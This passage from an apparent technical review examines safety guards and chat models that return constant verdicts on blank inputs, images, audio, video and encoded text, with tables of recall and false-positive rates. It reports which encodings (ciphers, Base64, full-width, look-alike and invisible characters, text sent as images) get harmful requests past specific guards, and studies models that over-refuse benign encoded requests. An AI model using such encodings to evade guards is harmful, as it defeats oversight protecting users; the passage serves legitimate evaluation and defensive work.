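| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| MultiGuard | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
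| MiniCPM-o-4.5, fine-tuned as a guard | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OmniGuard-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Larger general-purpose models mostly did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.00 throughout, although Qwen3-Omni-30B still flagged 19% of the blank images.

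A guard that always returns "unsafe" must flag every blank input, so a single blank that passes rules out a constant "unsafe" verdict. But a guard can flag blanks and still vary its verdict on real content. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged essentially all the silent clips but only 12% of the harmful recordings in AJailBench, one of the collections from which Wang and colleagues made those clips. MultiGuard flagged 79% of blank images but almost none of the ordinary pictures in MME, a general test of image understanding. These guards have a bad default for empty inputs, which is a different fault from a constant verdict.

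A guard that always returns "safe" gets a perfect score on this test because it never flags a blank. In Wang and colleagues' results, both sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni and both sizes of OmniGuard had a false positive rate of 0.00 on masked text. All four were also among the five models with a recall of 0.00 on harmful requests in ciphers, so their scores on masked text did not reveal that they missed essentially every enciphered request. A guard that ignored its input and always returned "safe" would have had the same two scores.

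A blank input is most useful when compared with the original. If a guard flags a harmful image but passes a blank image of the same size with the same accompanying text, the picture's content affected the verdict. If the tester also changes the text, either change could have caused the different verdict.

The choice of blank image also affects the result. In the tissue study, Sinhal and colleagues replaced the pictures with plain grey, and the prompt that forbade a chosen answer produced nine zeros instead of probabilities in every one of 1,800 calls. With random visual noise, which also contains no tissue, the same prompt produced usable probabilities 99.9% of the time. A tester who tried only the grey image might have concluded that the model always refuses when it has no information.

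The test used a grey image instead of a white one because the prompt described one of the nine types as white or nearly empty glass, so a white image would have looked like a real example of that type.

When another prompt asked for the three most likely types, the model gave a plausible answer to the grey image nearly every time: 70% background, 20% fat and 10% debris. A well-formed answer is therefore no evidence that the model received a real picture.

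Sinhal and colleagues also warn against treating the 1,800 grey images as 1,800 independent tests, because every call contained identical data. They describe the result as one response repeated. The noise images all differed, so a rate calculated from them is more meaningful.

### Repeating the test after updates

A clean result applies only to the version tested. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCPM-o-4.5 to work as a guard. This raised its recall on AIAH, a collection of harmful audio, from 0.76 to 0.98, but also raised its false positive rate on silent clips from 0.00 to 0.96. The fine-tuned model still accepted 99% of the harmless spoken questions in another test, so the usual measurements, recall on harmful audio and false positives on harmless speech, would not have revealed the change.

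Updates can also make a model's nearly constant answers more varied without making them much more accurate. After Malik and colleagues trained their compressed model further, its share of "A" answers on MMLU fell from 98.6% to 48.4%, but its accuracy rose only from 23% to 24%. A tester who checks only how often the updated model gives its most common answer would miss how little its accuracy improved.

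A change to the threshold, prompt, parser, gateway or hosting region can produce a constant verdict even when the classifier stays the same. The tester can save a small set of controls, matched harmful and benign inputs, and blanks for each channel, and run it after every such change as well as after each new version of the classifier. Storing the raw scores lets the tester notice a shift before all the scores fall on one side of the threshold.

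## The same request sent as text and as an image

The most direct evidence of a constant verdict comes from *0%, 45%, or 99%*, in which Zhang and colleagues sent guards the same 100 harmful requests as text and as images. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard test collection. In the text condition, each request arrived as ordinary text with no image. In the image condition, the same words arrived as a picture, and the text field held one fixed sentence. The researchers didn't encode or disguise anything, so any request a guard missed was plainly written.

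WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL accepts text and images. All three guards worked as gates. The researchers counted a block only when the response exactly matched the gate's fixed refusal, because a looser match would also have counted refusals written by the target model.

They then repeated both conditions with 100 ordinary and 100 difficult harmless requests from OR-Bench. The table shows how many of each 100 the guards blocked, with discrimination in percentage points.

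| Guard | Sent as | Harmful | Difficult benign | Ordinary benign | Discrimination (difficult) | Discrimination (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 | 22 | 87 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 | 71 | 80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 | 23 | 85 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 | 18 | 88 |

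Both text-only guards blocked most harmful requests sent as text but none sent as images, while GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 in either form. When the researchers put the guards in front of two other target models, the text-only guards' counts on harmful requests were the same. This mainly confirms that the software worked as intended, since a guard's verdict depends on its input and the inputs hadn't changed.

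Sending the same request as text and as an image isolates the effect of the channel. A developer who replaces a text guard with a new multimodal one usually changes the training data too, so a better benchmark score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading images.

### Blindness and a high miss rate

If the test included only harmful requests, the image result would look like a 100% miss rate. A developer might then retrain the guard or lower its threshold, but neither would help.

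WildGuard blocked 191 of the 300 requests when they were sent as text, including 91 benign ones. If it had blocked images at a tenth of that rate, it would have blocked about 19. It blocked none, harmful or benign, which makes it more likely that WildGuard gives every image the same verdict than that it is just less sensitive to images.

Neither guard has an image input, and the software dropped the pictures, so each guard classified the same sentence 300 times. The counts alone would also fit a threshold that is too high for pictures, but the guards' design rules that out.

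The constant label therefore depended on that sentence, and a more suspicious-sounding one might have made every verdict "unsafe". Wang and colleagues found something similar in guards that do accept images. They paired ordinary pictures with harmless instructions copied from image jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged 74% of these pairs, compared with 21% of inputs from the general image test the pictures came from.

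Both blind guards are text-only by design, so a developer could have predicted the result from the documentation, and it doesn't carry over to closed services or to systems that extract text from images first. Every picture contained typed words, so GuardReasoner-VL's good result doesn't show how it handles photographs. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the exact rates would hold elsewhere, because the benign results come from a single target model and WildGuard's false positive rates on the two benign text sets differ by a factor of six. The number of harmful answers a blind guard lets through also depends on the target model.

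### The price of a guard that reads images

GuardReasoner-VL closes the gap, but it blocked 81 of the 100 difficult benign images and 11 of the 100 ordinary ones. The text-only guards blocked none of these, so an operator who switches from them to GuardReasoner-VL will catch more harmful images but also get complaints about harmless ones being blocked.

The rate on ordinary images matters more for most products. With 100 inputs, its 95% interval is about 6% to 19%. Suppose a service receives 10,000 such images, ten of them harmful. At the measured rates, the guard would block all or nearly all of the ten and about 1,100 harmless ones, so roughly 99 of every 100 blocks would be mistakes.

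GuardReasoner-VL made about as many false positives on text as on images, and neither difference between its channels was statistically significant, so the image channel itself doesn't seem to cause them. An operator might therefore keep Llama Guard 3 for text, where it blocked only one ordinary request in 100, and use GuardReasoner-VL only for images. That would mean accepting Llama Guard 3's lower recall on text.

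Other image guards also wrongly flag many difficult benign inputs. Jiang and colleagues tested six guards on 428 image-text pairs in which one part may look unsafe alone but the whole is harmless, such as a reference to a fictional scene. The guards flagged between 43% and 78% of them.

The guards vary much more on ordinary pictures. In Wang and colleagues' results, the two sizes of OmniGuard flagged 2% and 3% of the general image test, while the two sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 20% and 21%. An operator's choice of guard therefore heavily affects how many ordinary pictures are flagged.

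Attackers can also cause false positives. Zhang and colleagues describe work by another team that altered ordinary images imperceptibly until a multimodal guard flagged them. The attack requires access to the guard's weights, and other guards flagged the altered images only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The team reported false positive rates of at most 0.4% on unaltered images, but it had first removed images that the guard flagged, so this figure is weak evidence of how often guards block harmless pictures.

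### Other ways to cover an unread channel

An operator can also convert the content into a format the existing guard can read, check the answer instead of the request, or refuse all input from the channel.

Text recognition software suits pictures of words. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, but their text results show the best it could do on their images. If the software read every word correctly, the guard would receive the same string as in the text condition and should return the same verdict. The second and third rows below are calculated on that assumption.

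| Arrangement for images | Harmful blocked | Difficult benign blocked | Ordinary benign blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only guard, no repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect text recognition, then WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Perfect text recognition, then Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 81 | 11 |
| Refuse every image | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Extracting the text and checking it with Llama Guard 3 looks attractive here because it would make far fewer mistakes than GuardReasoner-VL, although it would miss 19 harmful requests. But real text-recognition software would misread some images, and all photographs without writing would still get the same verdict. The software also wouldn't unscramble text that an attacker had disguised before turning it into an image. The models in Wang and colleagues' study flagged an average of 78% of requests in one collection of harmful text shown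 as images, but 43% in a collection that also disguised the content.

The equivalent for speech is transcription. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu and colleagues object that it keeps only the words, but they don't measure what it loses.

Jiang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between transcribing speech for a text-only guard and processing the audio directly. One of their audio collections appears to be a spoken version of Aegis 2.0, a text collection, since both have 1,928 requests and 813 responses. Two text-only guards had F1 scores of 85 and 87 on the written requests, and would score about the same on perfect transcripts of the spoken ones. Three models that process audio directly scored 82, 82 and 90 on the spoken requests. Transcription could therefore work about as well as direct processing when the harm is in the words. The same three models scored only 35 to 48 on MuTox,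 a collection of toxic speech, so direct processing doesn't guarantee good results either.

A developer can check a video by sending still frames to an image guard. Zhu and colleagues compared their guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, with GuardReasoner-VL, which they say treats video mostly as a series of images. On two collections of crime and violence videos, the 7-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL had F1 scores of 76 and 86, while GuardReasoner-Omni of the same size had scores of 90 and 96. GuardReasoner-Omni was trained partly on material from both collections, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of processing the video as a whole.

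Checking the target model's answer avoids the problem of unread inputs, provided the answer is text. Jiang and colleagues had guards label 14,000 responses to requests that combined text and an image. Qwen3Guard, which read only the text, had an F1 of 63. The image-text guards scored between 56 and 65, and the best guard that accepts all four modalities scored 72. Not seeing the image seems to lower a guard's score here, but by less than when the guard has only the request to check.

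Two of the image-text guards had the same F1, 56.40. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but both guards would also get this score if they flagged every response and 39% of the responses were harmful. The confusion counts would show whether they flagged every response.

Refusing every input in a channel is simple and can score well on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. Qwen3Guard detected 36% of the requests in Jiang and colleagues' main benchmark. If it had also refused every request without text, its recall would have been 75%, higher than GuardReasoner-Omni's 71.5%. It would also have blocked every harmless request without text, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

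### Recall across combinations of inputs

In the same benchmark, the percentages of harmful requests that five guards flagged varied by combination, as shown below. A dash means the guard didn't accept that combination and gave no verdict.

| Input | Requests | Qwen3Guard (text) | Nemotron 3.5 (text, image) | SingGuard (text, image) | SafeWatch (text, video) | GuardReasoner-Omni (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
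| Text + image | 1,849 | 66 | 62 | 96 | – | 71 |
| Text + audio | 1,700 | 59 | 49 | 60 | – | 70 |
| Text + video | 1,300 | 62 | 55 | 64 | 28 | 69 |
| Image + audio | 1,500 | – | 7 | 46 | – | 79 |
| Image + video | 1,200 | – | 8 | 53 | 15 | 78 |
| Audio + video | 1,300 | – | – | – | 16 | 79 |
| Text + image + audio | 475 | 44 | 42 | 86 | – | 65 |
| Text + image + video | 325 | 53 | 49 | 84 | 23 | 56 |
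| Text + audio + video | 375 | 46 | 41 | 51 | 19 | 63 |
| Image + audio + video | 325 | – | 5 | 45 | 11 | 62 |
| All four | 675 | 48 | 46 | 86 | 20 | 61 |

NVIDIA's Nemotron guard flagged 107 of the 1,500 requests that combined an image with audio (7.13%), so its verdict there is weak but not constant. The guard didn't receive the audio, and some requests were harmful only in the recording. That can't be the main reason for the low rate, because SingGuard, another image-text guard, also received only the images and flagged 694.

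Nemotron seems to get little from images in this benchmark. Its recall falls to 8% or less whenever text is missing. When text is present, its recall is always slightly below that of Qwen3Guard, which reads only text. Nemotron may be a poor fit for these inputs, since NVIDIA designed it for a text prompt with an optional image.

A classifier can have respectable recall without reading every part of a request. Qwen3Guard flagged 59% of the requests that combined text with audio, but it never received the recordings. Its verdict on a given text is the same whatever the audio contains, so the 59% measures only how it responded to the text.

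In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues made 100 groups of requests, 25 each with harmful text, a harmful image, harmful audio or harmful video. Within each group, they kept the harmful part and added one, two and then three harmless parts. Qwen3Guard flagged 31, 30 and 30 requests at the three stages, although only 25 groups contained harmful text. At least five of the requests it flagged at each stage therefore had harmless text, and these counted as successes because another part, which it couldn't read, was harmful.

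GuardReasoner-Omni received every part of the input, and its verdicts varied. However, its recall fell from 73% to 59% and then 56% as harmless parts accumulated, because they made the unchanged harmful part harder for it to detect.

Including benign inputs also changes the ranking of combinations. GuardReasoner-Omni's recall on image plus audio is 79%, one of its highest, but it also flagged 44% of 75 harmless image-audio inputs, compared with 12% of 75 harmless text-image inputs. Recall minus the false-positive rate is about 35 points for image plus audio and 59 for text plus image. These differences are only rough estimates of how well the model separates harmful from harmless inputs, because the researchers made the benign inputs by removing the harmful parts from larger requests.

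### Results by modality in Omni-UBench

Wang and colleagues made a separate comparison in Omni-UBench, measuring recall on harmful requests in nine combinations of modalities. The averages cover 15 models, except in combinations that include video, which two of the models don't accept.

| Input | Average recall | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
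| Image | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Audio | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Video | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Text + image | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Text + audio | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Text + video | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text + image + audio | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Text + video + audio | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Models that accept images and audio flag harmful content in those formats about as often as in text. Recall is lower for video alone but recovers when text or speech accompanies it, perhaps because the words reveal the harm.

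GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged only 8% of these harmful videos, despite its F1 scores of 90 and 96 on the crime and violence collections. It flagged 47% of the inputs in a general video test. The two sets of videos come from different sources, but a guard that flags ordinary videos more often than harmful ones is probably responding to something other than harm.

Zero recall on one dataset doesn't show that a classifier gives the same verdict on every input in the channel. Phi-4-Multimodal, a general-purpose model, had a recall of 0.00 on one set of harmful audio and 0.57 on another. Qwen3-Omni-30B had an F1 of 0.00 on UCF-Crime but 0.34 out of 100 on a set of violent videos. An F1 above zero requires at least one correct flag, so Qwen3-Omni-30B doesn't give the same verdict on every video.

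Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also flags images indiscriminately. It flagged 98% of the harmful images and 93% of those in the general image test, but only 1% of the images containing disguised text, so its verdicts do vary.

The results sort as follows:

| Guard and input | Evidence | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on images | No flags in 300 inputs; images never reach the guard | Constant "safe" |
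| Qwen3Guard on audio accompanied by text | Audio never reaches the guard | Constant for any given text |
| Qwen3Guard on requests without text | Guard not run | No verdict |
| Nemotron on image + audio | 107 flags in 1,500 harmful requests | Weak |
| SafeWatch on audio + video | 16% recall | Weak |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B on crime and violence videos | F1 of 0.00 and 0.34 out of 100 | Almost no correct flags; not constant for video |
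| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B on video | Flags 8% of harmful and 47% of ordinary inputs | Varies, but not with harm |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on images | Flags 98% of harmful and 93% of ordinary inputs | Nearly always "unsafe" on these two sets |

### Harm that exists only in the combination

Guarding every channel separately still leaves one gap. Suppose a system runs one guard on the text and another on the image, and blocks the request if either guard flags its part. Even if both guards judge their own parts perfectly, the system returns "safe" for every pair in which the text and the image are each harmless alone. Some of these pairs are harmful in combination, as in the earlier rooftop example.

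The system needs a classifier that judges the text and the image together, because improving either guard can't fix this. Such joint judgment is hard for current models. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 8,187 image-text pairs built from real photographs. Human annotators labelled the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that refers to a harmful topic without promoting harm, such as a picture of a chemistry textbook with a question about what the mixtures could make.

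The image, the text and the pair were each given one of three labels, which makes 27 possible patterns, of which 17 occurred. When all three were unsafe, models classified about 90% of pairs correctly. When the image and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. An answer of "borderline" counted as an error, so some of these mistakes may have been less serious than calling an unsafe pair safe.

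Models often failed to combine the image and the text correctly. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified each part correctly on its own. Palaskar and colleagues also prompted models to assess the image, then the text, then the combination. This raised GPT-4o's F1 from 46 to 54 but changed the stronger models' scores by about a point or less. The best score with this prompt was about 64, compared with 91 for human annotators.

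These were general-purpose models used as classifiers, and the newest date from 2025, so dedicated guards or newer models might do better. Omni-UBench includes results for dedicated guards on SIUO, a collection in which the text and images are safe separately but harmful together. Average recall was 39%. The two sizes of OmniGuard caught only 5% and 8% of the harmful inputs, close to the 2% and 3% of ordinary image inputs that they flagged. The two sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni caught 62% and 73%, but they also wrongly flagged many more ordinary pictures.

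Models also make the opposite mistake, treating a pair as unsafe because one part looks unsafe, even when the whole is educational. Reducing one error can increase the other. When Palaskar and colleagues changed Gemini 1.5's instructions, its refusals fell from 62% to 10% for borderline requests, but also from 91% to 54% for unsafe ones.

Training may offer a better trade-off. Jiang and colleagues trained their own guard, PerceptGuard, to score each part of a request as well as the whole. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the risk scores of the parts and r is the score of the whole, each between 0 and 1, then for requests that are harmful only in combination the training adds a penalty of

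max(0, 0.2 + max(r₁, r₂, …) − r).

The penalty is zero only when the whole scores at least 0.2 higher than its riskiest part. For example, if two harmless-looking parts score 0.1 and 0.2 and the whole scores 0.3, the penalty is 0.1. A similar penalty discourages the guard from lowering a harmful part's score when harmless content is added, and another discourages it from raising the score when both the parts and the whole are safe.

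Together, these penalties raised recall on the full benchmark from 71% to 76%. Training the guard to explain its verdicts and identify the type of attack raised recall further, to 86%. PerceptGuard flagged 9% of the 550 benign controls, compared with 24% for GuardReasoner-Omni, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more inputs indiscriminately. However, the same team built both the guard and the benchmark, and PerceptGuard still flagged 43% of the difficult harmless image-text pairs.

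## Encoded text: verdicts that follow the format

A text-only guard gives every image the same verdict because it never receives the image. A guard does receive encoded text, but it can still give every encoded input the same verdict. It may pass them all because it can't recover their meaning, or flag them all because it reacts to how the text looks.

Encodings differ in how much they hide. Ciphers and codes such as Base64 replace every character, so the words disappear. Reorderings keep the characters or words but change their order. Surface changes leave the text almost readable to a person. They include swapping letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, using unusually wide or bold versions of letters, and putting invisible characters between letters.

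Language models process text as tokens, and a familiar word is usually only one or two. A person would barely notice letters replaced with look-alikes, but Zhang and colleagues found that they roughly quadruple the number of tokens per character. A guard trained on ordinary text therefore receives a much longer sequence of unfamiliar tokens, so it makes sense to test each encoding as a separate channel.

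Some filters are designed to treat an unusual form as a warning sign. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested one based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It flagged 16% of unsafe prompts in their original wording and 29% after they applied ten kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers. It also flagged 27% of harmless English prompts.

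### Target models that refuse both arms

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues looked for constant refusals in target models. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 benign counterparts, both in plain text and with letters replaced by look-alikes. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused and the harm gap (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on benign ones) in percentage points.

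| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: benign | Plain: harm gap | Look-alike: harmful | Look-alike: benign | Look-alike: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 of the 100 harmful encoded requests and 99 of the 100 benign ones. Its modal share was 0.99, so its behaviour was nearly constant. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 of the harmful requests but only 30 of the benign ones.

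A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank Llama above Qwen here and make all four models look similar. Refusal rates on harmful requests spanned 57 points across the models in plain text but only 8 points with look-alike letters, barely more than four identical models would show by chance (p = 0.03). On benign requests, the span grew from 15 points to 69.

Mistral-7B would be the most misleading case. Under the encoding, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%, which looks like a large improvement in safety, but its refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. Its harm gap fell by 9 points, which could be due to chance. The other three models' gaps fell by 20 to 82 points, and those declines were statistically significant.

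Some of these "refusals" could just repeat the encoded message, which the judging model counts as a refusal. When the researchers gave it 1,500 encoded messages in place of responses, it classified every one as a refusal. For look-alike letters, removing responses that repeated the message barely changed the harm gap on any of the four models, so this encoding passed the researchers' repetition check. The models could also decode most of the messages.

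The measurements are also somewhat noisy, since repeating a run changed the harm gap by 1 to 6 points. The researchers also chose all their thresholds on the same 200 requests they used to report results. Neither problem plausibly explains a fall from 82 points to 0, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

### A second encoding with different results

The researchers tried seven encodings in total. Only two of them passed the checks on more than one model: look-alike letters and the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. None of the models could read two of the others, one of which was Base64, and the remaining three produced too many repeated messages on three of the four models. These are the results for bold letters, with the gap for look-alike letters from the same runs:

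| Model | Bold: harmful refused | Bold: benign refused | Bold: harm gap | Look-alike: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 41% | 18 points | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 9% | 77 points | 59 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 6% | 38 points | 42 points |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | Undefined: can't read it | 25 points |

Llama refused most requests in look-alike letters but only about half of those in bold letters, so whether a model gives nearly the same verdict on every input depends on the encoding as well as the model. Qwen's harm gap was nearly as large with bold letters as in plain text. A result from one encoding may not apply to another, even when both change only how the letters look.

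Mistral refused every message written in bold letters, but it couldn't decode any of them, so the researchers don't count this as a failure to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Going by refusal counts alone, the result looks almost the same as Llama's on look-alike letters.

Keeping only the encodings that passed the repetition check may also make the loss look more typical than it is, because encodings with a larger remaining harm gap failed the check more often.

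### The wrapper's share of the loss

The wrapper control, which puts plain text inside the instructions that announce the encoding, splits each model's loss into a part caused by the instructions and a part caused by the changed characters. All figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Plain gap | Gap in wrapper | Encoded gap | Lost to wrapper | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
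| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

The instructions alone, with no letters changed, removed most of Llama's harm gap and raised its refusals of benign requests from 10% to 83%. Llama therefore seems to react mainly to being told that a message is encoded. The instructions had little effect on Qwen, and nearly all of the loss in its harm gap came from the changed characters.

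Tülu 3's loss from the characters was too small to distinguish from zero, and so was Mistral's apparent gain from the wrapper. The two parts could need different remedies. For example, training on harmless messages with a similar introduction might help Llama but would probably do little for Qwen.

### The same model at three stages of training

The four models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how training affects the harm gap. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a version of the model from each stage of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third rewards it for answers that software can check.

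| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain text: benign refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain text: harm gap | 55 points | 79 points | 80 points |
| Look-alike letters: harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alike letters: benign refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Look-alike letters: harm gap | 20 points | 29 points | 46 points |
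| Gap lost to the encoding | 35 points | 50 points | 34 points |

The last two training stages raised the harm gap by 26 points for encoded requests (95% interval 14 to 38) and by 25 points for plain-text requests, so the difference between the two barely changed. The training made the model better at separating harmful from benign requests in general, but did not specifically improve its handling of encoded ones.

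Someone testing only harmful requests would have missed the improvement and might have concluded that safety training had made the model less safe. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, which is not a statistically significant change. With two other encodings, refusals of harmful requests fell by 17 and 21 points while the harm gap grew, although many of those results failed the repetition check.

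### Guards that pass ciphers

The guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* mostly gave the opposite constant verdict. Zhang and colleagues sent Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard the same JailbreakBench requests in 19 encodings: twelve ciphers and codes, two reorderings and five surface changes.

WildGuard flagged none of the 100 harmful requests in any of the twelve ciphers and codes. Llama Guard flagged 2 of 100 under one simple letter substitution and none under the other eleven. Neither guard flagged any request written with its characters in reverse order. In plain text, the two guards flagged 99 and 98 of the same 100 requests, so they could detect the harmful content when it wasn't encoded.

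Each result of zero flags is consistent with a true flag rate of up to about 4%, and the twelve tests reuse the same 100 requests. Even so, a "safe" verdict from these guards on a message in one of these ciphers gives almost no information about whether the message is safe.

Results on the surface changes varied much more. The benign figures in the table below are the share of harmful requests flagged minus the published discrimination.

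| Form | Llama Guard 3: harmful | Llama Guard 3: benign | Discrimination | WildGuard: harmful | WildGuard: benign | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 23 | 75 | 99 | 45 | 54 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 39 | 53 | 75 | 23 | 52 |
| Invisible characters | 83 | 29 | 54 | 71 | 23 | 48 |
| Added accent marks | 79 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 53 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
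| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 36 | 73 | 29 | 44 |

On text in full-width letters, which are wide versions of ordinary ones, Llama Guard flagged 85 harmful requests, while WildGuard labeled all 200 inputs "safe". WildGuard works about as well on look-alike letters as on plain text, so testing it on one of these changes would not have shown how it handles the other.

Llama Guard's 85 flags are also less impressive given that it flagged 53 benign requests, 30 more than in plain text. The form (or the instructions around it) seems to make Llama Guard more likely to flag harmless messages. WildGuard, by contrast, flagged fewer benign requests under every encoding in the table than in plain text.

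### What a probe can show about an unread message

Zhang and colleagues ran a probe (a small classifier) on each guard's internal activations to find out whether the guard had recovered the content of the requests it passed.

They trained the probe to separate harmful from benign requests in plain text, then applied it, without retraining, to the guard's activations on the encoded requests. If the guard had converted the encoded text into something like its plain meaning, the probe should still have separated the two groups. For each guard, they tried all 32 layers at two positions in the text and kept the best of the 64 results.

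A probe like this can succeed for reasons unrelated to meaning. The researchers therefore added controls one at a time and counted how many of the 19 encodings still gave a usable result:

| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats randomly shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Also beats labels shuffled among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also beats its own results on encodings that the underlying model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
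| Also works on requests that the probe has not seen in plain text | 3 | 4 |

The first control, the usual significance test, was far too lenient. The researchers asked the general-purpose model behind each guard to decode the messages. Llama Guard's model failed completely on 12 of the 19 encodings, and WildGuard's failed completely on 14. Therefore, at least 10 of the 17 initial positive results for Llama Guard, and 7 of the 12 for WildGuard, were probably false.

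Length explained many of these, because encoding preserves the difference in length between the harmful and benign requests. The last control tests the probe on requests whose plain versions were not in its training data, because an encoded request can produce activations similar to those of its plain version, which the probe would have been trained on with its label. This control lowered the highest AUROC from 0.985 to 0.845.

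These controls overturned the most striking early finding, in which probe results suggested that Llama Guard recognised 77% of the harmful requests in one alphabet-shift cipher but flagged none of them. The underlying model couldn't decode the cipher at all, and the probe scored only slightly higher on it than on other unreadable encodings.

A further check, based on the wrapper, removed WildGuard's result for accent marks because WildGuard flagged 44 of 100 harmless plain requests inside that wrapper but only 25 of the encoded harmful ones. Three encodings remained for each guard: look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order. The researchers treat reversed word order as a control because it leaves every word intact.

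For the other encodings, they record the probe's result as "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded", because a linear probe at a single position could miss content that the guard represents in a more complicated way. "Unmeasured" means only that the probe failed to give a usable reading, without making a claim about the guard. Storing both results as "no" would make every probe failure look like evidence that the guard couldn't read the text.

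*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from similar evidence. Its probes separated harmful from harmless text in five character ciphers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and it concludes that the underlying model could not interpret the ciphers. This explanation is likely, especially for a small model, but asking the model to decode the messages would test it more directly.

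Invisible characters provide the clearest remaining case of a guard passing content it had recovered. Per 100 harmful requests, the probe detected harm in 8 that Llama Guard passed and 7 that WildGuard passed. These figures were 17 and 23 before the test on unseen requests.

Even these figures are weak evidence. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that a quarter of benign requests count as decoded. Llama Guard missed 17 harmful requests in this form and WildGuard missed 29. If the missed requests had looked just like benign ones to the probe, about 4 of Llama Guard's and 7 of WildGuard's would still have counted as decoded. WildGuard's result is no higher than the threshold alone would produce, and Llama Guard's is uncertain because it ranges from 2 to 16 across different splits of the data.

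### Do these guards react to the format alone?

If a guard flagged messages just because they looked encoded, it would often flag requests in which the probe found no harmful content. Zhang and colleagues found at most 1 such request per 100 in the six results that passed every check. The figure was higher in only two other cases, both with Llama Guard, at 8 for accent marks and 5 for full-width letters. They conclude that little evidence suggests either guard responds only to format.

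That conclusion depends on a lenient threshold, at which half of all benign requests register as decoded, and on a probe trained on the plain versions of the same requests. With a stricter threshold and a probe not trained on those versions, the count rises to between 7 and 26 per 100. The researchers expect this to be an overcount, because a weaker probe misses content that is there, but format could still have a substantial effect.

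The flag rates are better evidence than the probe. A guard that flagged anything strange-looking would have flagged Base64, and neither guard did. On the surface changes they could handle, both guards flagged many more harmful requests than benign ones. Llama Guard's extra flags on harmless full-width text suggest that the format can still influence a verdict without determining it.

At first, this seems to conflict with the results for target models. Meta built Llama Guard 3 from the same model family as the target model Llama-3.1-8B. Both received the same requests in look-alike letters, with nearly identical introductions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the benign requests, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 92% of the harmful requests and 39% of the benign ones.

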